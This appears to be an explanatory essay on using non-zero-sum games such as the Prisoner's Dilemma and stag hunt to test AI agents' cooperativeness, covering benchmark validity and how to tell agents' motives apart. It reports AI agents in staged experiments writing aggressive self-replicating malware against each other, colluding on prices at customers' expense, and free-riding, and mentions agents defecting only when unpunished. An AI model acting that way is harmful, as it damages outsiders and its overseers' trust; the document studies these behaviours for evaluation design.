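# Non-zero-sum games as tests of cooperative AI: what makes such a game a valid measure

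## Games, payoffs and what makes a test valid

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others choose. Economists, biologists and political scientists use its small invented games to think about bargaining, war and the overuse of common land. AI researchers now use the same games, and larger ones with the same structure, to test AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task through a series of actions. Most agents today are built on large language models. The researchers have agents play with each other or with people, and treat the agents' moves as evidence of how cooperative they are.

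An agent may share a resource because it seeks results that suit everyone, because sharing happened to raise its own payoff, or because its training data included the textbook answer. Whether an observer can tell from the agent's moves which explanation is right depends mostly on how the designer set up the rules and payoffs.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in the technical sense has players who each follow a strategy, which is a complete plan of what to do in every situation that can arise in the game. In a game with a single move, the strategy is just that move. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

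In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, with no binding agreement between them. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does: 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which means a combination of strategies in which no player can raise their own payoff by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and here both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A social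 dilemma is a game like this one, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if all do so.

In a single round, only the order of the four payoffs matters, so researchers can change the numbers and the story and keep the dilemma. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presented it to AI models as an investment game in which two investors each pick "project green" or "project blue". If both pick green, they earn 5 points each, and if both pick blue, they earn 3 each. If they pick differently, the blue investor earns 7 and the green investor 2. Picking blue is defection, but the wording doesn't reveal this. Games with many rounds usually add a second condition, that steady cooperation must earn more than taking turns exploiting each other. Both versions meet it (3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0, and 5 + 5 is more than 7 + 2). Over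 many rounds, a strategy is also a rule for responding to earlier moves. The most famous such rule, tit-for-tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to bring down, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *ZenGen* (2026) describes this as high-payoff cooperation against a safe alternative. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who has gone for the stag, so hunting it together is a Nash equilibrium, but so is each hunting a hare. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner rather than a temptation to betray him. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting the stag alone 0. A hunter who cares only about his own payoff should then go for the stag if he thinks the chance that the other will join him is above three in four, and otherwise take the hare.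 An agent that fails to cooperate in a stag hunt may therefore be no more selfish than one that succeeds, and may just be less confident that its partner will cooperate.

### Three kinds of game

What players' moves can reveal depends on how far their interests agree. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, gives the standard case, in which a win counts as +1 and the matching loss as −1. It traces the theory to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In constant-sum games, the payoffs add up to some other fixed total, so one side's gain still comes at the other's expense.

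If a game's payoffs add up to the same total at every outcome, it has no win-win outcome, meaning one that leaves every player better off than the one they would otherwise reach. If outcome B gave every player more than outcome A, the total at B would be higher, which is impossible. An agent that fights to the end in chess has therefore passed up no chance of a joint gain. With three or more players, two can ally and both gain, which calls for some of the same skills as cooperation, but the other players together lose as much as the allies gain.

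The usual categories of games are not much help in identifying non-zero-sum games. *Learning to Play* classifies bridge as collaborative, and bridge partners do share a score, but the game is zero-sum between the two pairs because everything one pair wins comes from the other.

Common-payoff games, in which all players always receive the same score, are at the opposite end. They are a flawed test of whether an agent is cooperative because they give selfish and generous agents the same incentives. Let *u* be the common score and *n* the number of players. A selfish agent tries to maximize *u*, a generous agent that wants the largest total for the group tries to maximize *n* × *u*, and an agent that cares only about the others tries to maximize (*n* − 1) × *u*. All three rank the outcomes in the same order, so they have no reason to play differently if they have equal skill and equal beliefs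 about their teammates.

Such a game can measure capability, what an agent is able to do, rather than disposition, what it tends to do when it has the choice. *The Alignment League Benchmark*, a suite of this type from the AI company Softmax, places agents in randomly drawn teams and gives each team one collective score, to find the agents whose teams do better than others. In its first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, teammates gather resources and run machines on an asteroid while fending off a rogue swarm, and they can signal only by movement and a few emoji-like signs. Random teams are a sensible way to identify good teammates, but this design doesn't show whether the same agents would still help if doing so could lower a private score.

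Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, can separate selfish agents from those that value how others fare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that wants the highest sum of both payoffs cooperates whatever it expects its partner to do. The sum is 6 rather than 5 if the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the partner defects. A selfish agent defects in both cases. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) turns this into a general rule for designers. A model may cooperate because cooperation serves its own ends or because it values how others fare, and behaviour alone is informative only where the two explanations predict different moves. A mixed-motive game makes such a difference possible but does not guarantee it, since over many rounds cooperation may also benefit a selfish player.

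Most of life involves mixed motives, according to *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course. Its exercises include several people who fish from the same lake to feed their families, and two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate and each slightly prefer a different spot. Another reason the course gives for concentrating on mixed motives is that companies already have a commercial incentive to make agents work well where everyone shares a goal. Developers could simply build agents to be friendly, but according to the course they can also make money from agents that bargain hard and resist exploitation.

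### Agents that deal with other agents

This was long a concern about the future. The same course gives a now dated description of current language models as very accommodating and not very strategic, so that no harmful social dilemmas stand out yet. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in August 2026, starts from the fact that agents now take on work in shared codebases and markets, and acknowledges that "we know very little" about how they behave there together.

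Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026), a news report on those experiments, describes one in which three agents running Anthropic's Claude models worked on the same software project with contradictory instructions, each unaware of the others. They repeatedly took one another for saboteurs and answered with increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Models differed a great deal: Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of cases, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 tended to settle the matter by force. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel quickly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers restricted communication, the agents matched prices to the cent through a public board. These were staged experiments, so they are no measure of how often such things happen in ordinary use. They do show why a developer would want to know, before release,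 which way a model leans. (The pricing game is also a warning about the word "cooperative", since the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense.)

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents in social dilemmas, points out that the popular leaderboards for language models offer little guidance on how agents decide when other agents are involved. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that developers cannot in general predict coordination failures by testing each agent alone, because one agent's well-meant action can cause another to fail.

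*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on the Australian government's industry website, recommends assembling all the agents as they will be configured in deployment and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled copy of that setting. This advice suits an organisation that knows its configuration, but the developer of a general model usually doesn't. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents of different owners to negotiate prices, make bookings and decide which applications reach a shortlist, mostly out of any person's sight. Nobody can rehearse all of those interactions. A game is an easier substitute to run, and it has the advantage that its designer knows every payoff. Whether its results carry over to deployment is a separate and difficult question.

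### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can check directly. A cooperative disposition can't be checked directly either, so the psychologists' vocabulary fits it well.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. A written exam on traffic rules has high construct validity as a test of knowing the rules, but much lower validity as a test of driving ability. The other terms refer to ways of checking construct validity.

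- Convergent validity means that tests of one quality agree with each other. A new bathroom scale should rank the members of a family as the doctor's scale does.
- Discriminant validity means that a test does not merely track some other quality. A maths exam full of long, wordy problems lacks it if the marks mostly follow how well the pupils read.
- Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts behaviour outside the test. A job interview has it to the extent that people who interview well go on to work well.

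AI benchmarks often neglect these checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model then screened out papers that plainly did not fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked those by hand and kept 445. They answered the same questions about each paper: what the benchmark claimed to measure, what task it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers concluded.

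Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts on the values its makers intend, were often meant to measure disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of papers used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so for most papers a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and about a third compared it with other benchmarks of similar qualities, which is the first step towards checking convergent validity.

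The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). As Bean and colleagues acknowledge, the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also ends before most of the current work on games between language-model agents, so it shows the habits that researchers brought to that work.

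The review ends with eight recommendations for benchmark makers. They should define the quality they want to measure, and measure its parts separately if it has any. They should avoid testing unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, choose items that represent the whole range of the task, and state the limits of any older dataset they reuse. They should also check whether the items have leaked into training data, report uncertainty, study the errors, and argue openly that the score measures that quality.

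Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They find it a generally valid test of school maths, though leaked questions have probably inflated the scores over time. The problem comes when people treat the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". Concluding that an AI is cooperative because it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma overgeneralises in the same way, and probably by more.

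### From benchmarks to games

The useful advice on applying all this to games is scattered across different texts. Even defining the quality to be measured is harder than it sounds. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, tabulates studies that scored language models by how often they cooperated in social dilemmas, the average amount they paid into a common pot, and the share of entrusted money they returned. Each score is reasonable to record, but it is far from obvious that they all measure one trait.

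Keeping out unrelated skills is easier. An agent that has misread the rules will make moves that look like choices but aren't. For the investment game, the researchers first quizzed each model on the rules, anonymity, the types of reputation and how the game matched players. They took the neutral story about projects from experiments with people, to guard against players who cooperate to look good.

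A game must also give the player a real choice. *Fig* (2026), a tool that generates multiplayer text games to order, requires the behaviour under test to be optional and useful in some circumstances. If the rules force cooperation, or if cooperating never helps the player, every agent plays alike and the designer can't learn how they differ. *Fig* also forbids deliberate adaptation of known games, which lowers the risk that a model has seen the answer in training. In *Signal Loom*, one of the generated games, players make matching contributions to public contracts. Each contribution uses up energy and may be wasted if nobody matches it, so players have to judge whether others will contribute too, much as in a stag hunt.

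*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) asks designers to specify the roles, who knows what, how the other players behave, what they remember and when play stops. It also asks them to report the group's success separately from measures of how the play unfolded. This matters because a group can do well when one member bullies the others. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which tested persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, adds that results vary with which models a researcher pairs, and that intent, attempt and effect need to be distinguished. For example, a failed attempt to cheat does not show up in the final score.

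### Game worlds built to reward cooperation

Some people would rather use games to train cooperative agents than to identify them. *Half-baked alignment idea*, a tentative forum post by ozb, proposes using reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train agents in a world whose inhabitants differ widely in intelligence. Food is plentiful but takes several agents to secure. Weaker agents can join forces against a stronger one, and every agent can expect to meet a smarter one eventually. ozb hopes the agents would learn something like tit-for-tat with a lean towards cooperation, and would treat weaker agents as they want stronger ones to treat them. In the comments, ozb added agents that cannot be copied, as stand-ins for humans, and a rule that everyone loses points whenever one of these stand-ins is harmed.

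One reader pointed to the "simbox", an older proposal for raising AI inside a simulation, and ozb answered that the new idea was more concrete about using game theory to design the rewards. Other commenters doubted that the lessons learned would still hold in a world with scarcer food, and one predicted an arms race in deception. Another case raised in the thread was an agent that plays tit-for-tat almost all the time and defects only when it can get away with it.

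That last agent is the one a tester should worry about. ozb was designing a training environment, where it makes sense for cooperation to be the best way to get food. In a test, the same payoffs would be a flaw, because a purely selfish agent would also cooperate to get the food. To distinguish a selfish agent from a cooperative one, the designer has to include some occasions when an agent would gain by defecting and nobody could punish it.

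## What it means to pursue win-win outcomes

A tester first has to define cooperation. A workable definition is a disposition to look for outcomes that leave every party better off, and to act on them when there is reason to expect the others to do their part. An agent that accepts good proposals but never makes any meets only part of this definition, as does one that makes good proposals and then breaks the agreement.

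Pursuing win-win outcomes is a narrower idea than the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of properties for cooperative agents. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It names four capabilities this takes: understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. Having these capabilities is different from pursuing win-win outcomes, because an agent could have all four and use them to cheat.

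*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) defines "cooperative intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals across many environments and partners. It uses settings in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. These settings are reasonable for measuring an agent's skill at cooperating but, like common-payoff games, they don't reveal whether it is disposed to cooperate.

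### Traits that look similar

Suppose an agent and its partner will get 5 points each if nothing changes, and the agent alone chooses among these options.

| Option | Agent | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Joint project | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Gift | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Grab | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Suppose an agent can grab the most for itself, make a gift that gives its partner the most and produces the largest total, or join a project with its partner that leaves both better off. Only the joint project benefits both, so an agent that pursues win-win outcomes picks it. A selfish agent picks the grab. An altruist that cares only about its partner picks the gift, and so does an agent that wants the largest total. A Prisoner's Dilemma with a trustworthy partner can't distinguish the win-win agent from these last two, because all three would cooperate.

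An agent that dislikes inequality would also choose the joint project. To distinguish it from an agent that pursues win-win outcomes, the designer can offer a choice between 5 each and a deal that gives the agent 6 and its partner 10. Both players gain more from the unequal deal, so an agent that pursues win-win outcomes takes it, while one that dislikes inequality enough turns it down.

Conditional cooperation, as in tit-for-tat, is closer to the definition because it also depends on what the other player does. But tit-for-tat only reacts, so if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other from then on. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. An agent looking for a better outcome for both would keep cooperating after a single defection.

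Obedience is easier to detect in principle. An agent that shares because its prompt tells it to will hoard if told to hoard, so the tester should vary the instructions and include some that leave the choice open. Poor planning can hide a willingness to cooperate, because a willing agent may fail to find the deal. To check for this, the tester can offer the agent a finished proposal. If it accepts and keeps good deals that it couldn't find itself, it lacked planning skill rather than willingness.

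### Exploiters and lopsided deals

If a tester only counts cooperative moves, an agent that keeps cooperating with a partner who always defects gets a perfect score. Over ten rounds of the same Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent earns 0 and its partner earns 50. If the agent had also defected, each would have earned 10. Its cooperation doesn't produce a win-win outcome, and it rewards the partner for exploiting the agent. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a set of test items on how models tend to behave, counts such conduct as a failure. Its items on collaboration treat "self-sacrificing transfers" and absorbing a partner's failures as wrong, along with refusing to coordinate.

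An agent need not give up at the first defection. Suppose two players are stuck in mutual defection, and one of them offers peace by cooperating for a single round. If the other defects again, the player who made the offer loses 1 point. If the offer works, each later round brings that player 3 points instead of 1. With ten rounds left after the offer, it is worth making if the chance of success is above one in twenty. "Reason to expect" should therefore be a fairly low bar when the stakes are like this.

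An agent can find a joint gain and keep nearly all of it. Suppose two agents can earn 10 points each alone or 100 together, and one proposes 89 for itself and 11 for the other. Both are better off, so the deal meets the definition, even though 79 of the 80 extra points go to one side. It seems better to report separately how many of the 80 points the pair obtained and how they divided them, since if the definition included fairness, a middling score could mean either a poor deal-finder or a greedy one. Greed will often lower the first figure anyway, because partners may refuse an insulting offer.

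Extortion needs more care. An agent might threaten to destroy its partner's 10 points unless the partner hands over 5. The partner does better by complying than by refusing, but worse than if the agent had never turned up. We must therefore compare each player's result with what they would have had without the threat. Dafoe and colleagues warn that skills useful for cooperation also help with coercion. Understanding a partner reveals their weaknesses, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

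### Cooperation that rests on a calculation

Some agents cooperate only because they have worked out that it pays. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a strategy for repeated games, "grim trigger", that cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Against such a partner, with the earlier payoffs, a selfish agent can earn 3 in every round or take 5 once and 1 in every round after that. If *p* is the chance that another round follows, cooperation pays when

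3 / (1 − *p*) > 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1/2.

The agent would always cooperate at *p* = 0.9 and defect immediately at *p* = 0.4. It doesn't have the disposition defined above, although nobody could tell from watching it at 0.9. This may be good enough for a user who knows that the incentives won't change, but a developer who releases a model into unknown situations can't be sure of that.

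An agent whose cooperation rests on a calculation may cooperate less as it gets better at calculating. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) report something like this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using a public goods game adapted from a 2006 experiment with people. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, regardless of what each had contributed. Each token in the pool therefore produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it.

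Before contributing, each agent chose between two institutions, each with its own pool. In one, members received another 20 tokens that they could use to sanction each other. Each token spent either gave a member one token or took three away. If everyone contributed everything, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed. The agents could not talk, and the researchers shuffled their identifiers every round. The prompts explained the rules without suggesting a goal.

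| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
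| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The top four models are conventional, and the others are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every conventional model contributed more on average than any reasoning model. Llama contributed as much as the people in the 2006 experiment, who averaged 18.3 tokens, but those people punished more than they rewarded, and all the models did the opposite.

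The agents also had to justify their choices. In an institution without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, which is correct whenever anyone else is in the group. Llama explained a full contribution as a way to maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues read this as an emphasis on collective benefit. It could equally be a selfish argument with a mistake in it, since a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor unless other members add rewards. Llama may therefore have been more cooperative only because it miscalculated its payoff.

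These results don't establish that reasoning reduces cooperation in general. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI, so they may have differed from the others in more than reasoning, and all nine configurations date from early 2025 or before. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, but earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, below the 40 each agent would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment is the likely reason, because each punishment costs the group four tokens in total and agents shifted from rewards towards punishments as effort rose. A tester who looked only at contributions would have rated the high-effort agents the most cooperative of the three.

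### Good goals and a terrible result

Developers can give each agent nearly the right goals and still get a poor outcome, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two AI agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality level for it from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. People want this number to be as high as possible, and the agents want almost the same thing. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 points if it chose the lower level, or 2 points if they tie.

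If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner gets 6. But if both choose 6, each gets 8, and dropping to 5 brings 9. The same temptation exists at every level down to 0, where both get 2 and neither can gain by moving. This is the game's only equilibrium, and the people who wanted a good service get the worst one possible. Common learning algorithms that consider only their own agent's payoff would end up there as well. Nor does it help to make the agents' goals still closer to people's, because with more quality levels to choose from, the bonus can be as small as one likes compared with what is at stake. (Economists know the game as the Traveler's Dilemma.)

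An agent with the disposition defined above would stay at 7 if it had reason to trust its partner. It would give up 1 point to spare its partner a loss of 3, and the users would get a good service. This is a reason to test for the disposition separately, even in models that seem well aligned when they work alone.

Agents with goodwill toward each other must still agree on a plan. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each player may aim for the one it slightly prefers. The combined result may then be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

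### Two sellers and their customers

In the service example, cooperation between the agents would benefit people outside the game, but in a market it may harm them. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that in some settings we do not want AI agents to cooperate. Their examples are firms that ought to compete on price and approaches to AI safety that rely on competition between AI systems.

Two sellers who stop undercutting each other both earn more, so the outcome is by definition win-win for the pair. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and buyers purchase 100 − *p* units at price *p*. If competition drives the price to zero, buyers gain 5,000 in value and the sellers earn nothing. If the sellers agree on the most profitable price, 50, they share 2,500, but the buyers' gain falls by 3,750 to 1,250.

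Software can arrive at this arrangement without anyone proposing it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run value of each of 15 possible prices, given the pair of prices from the previous period. It mostly picked the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tried another at random. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

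Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, two sellers reached between 0.70 and 0.90. In the combination the researchers studied most closely, the gain was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

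To test whether the high prices reflected collusion or just poor learning, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original cut unprofitable. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, which weakened the threat of punishment, the profit gain fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. The programs had learned something very like conditional cooperation, at the buyers' expense. Learning was slow, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle down with typical settings.

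In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two GPT-4 agents to each maximize a seller's long-run profit. They didn't tell the agents to avoid price wars or that the competitor was a machine. Within just 300 periods, the agents were setting prices above the competitive level. The researchers tested two versions of the prompt, one repeating that profit was the goal and the other adding that a lower price usually sells more units. Agents set high prices under both versions, but prices were substantially higher under the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's.

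The researchers also replaced some agents' notes to themselves with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agents then charged more. An August 2026 revision reports that the main results hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. So reasoning ability did not stop these agents from cooperating with a rival, whereas o1-mini used its reasoning to justify free-riding. One possible explanation for both results is that the models were pursuing their own side's payoff. Restraint served that goal better in a two-seller market with memory, and free-riding served it better in an anonymous group. The pricing agents were also following an instruction in their prompt to put profit first.

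Later work makes it harder to treat high prices as a trait of the model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents divided product markets among themselves. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences between sellers generally weaken collusion, but a difference in model size can strengthen it when the larger model sets a price and the smaller one follows.

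Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period kept prices high when they played against agents of the same type. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices. A tester could therefore find the same model collusive or competitive depending on how the software around it presents the market. Bichler and colleagues also found that high prices can arise without retaliation or restraint, since UCB, a standard algorithm that learns only from its own profits, held prices near the maximum when it played against itself.

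### Counting the people outside the game

A test that scores only the players would rate a successful cartel as excellent cooperation. The same problem arises outside markets. Dafoe and colleagues mention students who share answers in an exam and criminals who use reputation systems to find reliable accomplices. In July 2026, AI agents under test cooperated against an outside company. "Every party" in the definition must therefore include people who have no move in the game but are affected by its outcome.

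Taken literally, this would be too strict. An honest firm that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and few large deals leave everyone else unaffected. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question which kinds of cooperation do more good than harm overall. A game designer can avoid most of this question by including outsiders in the rules and giving them payoffs that the players can see.

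For example, a game might let two sellers share a delivery van, which lowers their costs and harms nobody in the game, and also let them fix prices, which takes money from buyers. The designer can set the numbers so that both arrangements add the same amount to the sellers' profits. A score based on joint profit would then rate them equally. An agent that pursues win-win outcomes would share the van but keep competing on price.

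## How much conflict and how much common interest the payoffs contain

A mixed-motive game can be nearly all conflict or nearly all common interest, and the payoff table rarely makes it obvious which. For two players there is an exact way to separate the two. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, write any two-player game as the sum of two simpler ones. The shared part is a common-payoff game, and the opposed part is a zero-sum game. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' payoffs at some outcome, then

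shared part = (*u*₁ + *u*₂) / 2

opposed part = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / 2

Player 1's payoff is the shared part plus the opposed part, and player 2's is the shared part minus the opposed part. Here is the split for the Prisoner's Dilemma table used earlier, with Row as player 1.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
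| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Row switches from cooperating to defecting, the shared part falls by 0.5 when Column cooperates and by 1.5 when Column defects. The opposed part rises by 2.5 in both cases, so Row gains 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Players would cooperate if they faced only the shared part and defect if they faced only the opposed part.

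Kalai and Kalai use the split between common interest and conflict to work out what two players should agree on if they can sign contracts and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. Together they would make $680 if the $3 vendor had the beach alone, but the $1 vendor would then earn only $80 at the airport.

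The best outcome in the shared part is worth $340 to each vendor. In the opposed part, best play by both sides gives the $3 vendor +$100 and the other −$100. Adding the two parts gives the $3 vendor $440 and the other $240, so the vendor on the beach should pay the other $160 a day, and both then earn $140 more than before. Kalai and Kalai (2013) show in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that the major theories of bargaining with threats agree on this answer when two fully informed players can transfer payoffs.

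The method needs binding agreements and payoffs that work like money. The split also depends on the units, because the method adds one player's points to the other's. For example, if Column always gets twice Row's score, the two have no conflict, yet the opposed part isn't zero. A test designer can avoid this problem by scoring both players on the same scale.

### Telling motives apart

The two parts correspond to two motives. A joint maximiser wants the highest total, *u*₁ + *u*₂, which is twice the shared part. A player with a positional preference wants the biggest lead, *u*₁ − *u*₂, which is twice the opposed part. A selfish player wants a high score, so it responds to both parts. To tell the three players apart, a tester again needs games in which they choose differently.

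The Prisoner's Dilemma singles out the joint maximiser, but the positional player always defects in it, just as the selfish one does. The difference between those two matters in practice. A selfish agent will accept any deal that pays, while a positional one will refuse a deal that helps its partner more than itself. (A game that scores players by rank makes even a selfish player behave like a positional one.)

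A stag hunt can separate them. In this version, hunters who both go after hares get in each other's way.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in Row's opinion, that Column will hunt the stag.

- A selfish Row expects 4*p* from the stag and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from the hare. The stag is at least as good if *p* ≥ 2/3.
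- A joint maximiser compares totals, 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) against 3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and is willing to hunt the stag if *p* ≥ 1/6.
- A positional Row expects a lead of −3(1 − *p*) from the stag and 3*p* from the hare. The hare is better at every *p*.

| Player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag hunt, *p* = 0.1 | Stag hunt, *p* = 0.4 | Stag hunt, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Defects | Hare | Hare | Stag |
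| Joint maximiser | Cooperates | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| Positional | Defects | Hare | Hare | Hare |

In the stag hunt at 0.1, everyone hunts hares, so the tester can't tell the players apart. At 0.9 only the positional player still hunts hares, and the other two remain indistinguishable. The tester can identify all three by combining the result at 0.9 with the Prisoner's Dilemma, though neither game is enough alone. An agent that cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and then took the hare at 0.9 would fit none of the three motives, so the tester should suspect a mistake or a memorised answer.

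This only works if the tester knows *p*. Otherwise, an agent that defects and then hunts hares could be positional, or it could be selfish and pessimistic. The simplest remedy is to ask the agent for a prediction before it moves, though it may not act on that prediction. The tester can also tell the agent how often a programmed partner hunts the stag, or let the agent move second. If the agent sees its partner hunt the stag, only a positional agent will still hunt hares.

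The tester needs one more comparison to identify an agent that pursues win-win outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both this agent and the joint maximiser cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate. In a single round with a partner who is sure to defect, the joint maximiser still cooperates, but the win-win agent defects because it has no reason to expect anything in return.

### How much concern a dilemma demands

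Real agents may well fall between selfishness and joint maximising. Suppose an agent counts each of its partner's points as worth *w* of its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates with a cooperator if 3 + 3*w* > 5, or *w* > 2/3. It cooperates with a defector if 5*w* > 1 + *w*, or *w* > 1/4. An agent that cooperates in this game whatever it expects its partner to do must therefore care about its partner's points at least two-thirds as much as its own. Other payoffs give other thresholds, so a tester could use several payoff tables to estimate an agent's *w*.

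Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, arrive at nearly the same arithmetic without assuming that anyone cares. Their *n* players sign a contract under which each keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Player *i* then receives

*s* × (own reward) + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

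The self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest fraction of their own payoffs that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. A high level means a mild dilemma. The lowest possible level for *n* players is 1/*n*, where everyone receives an equal share of the total.

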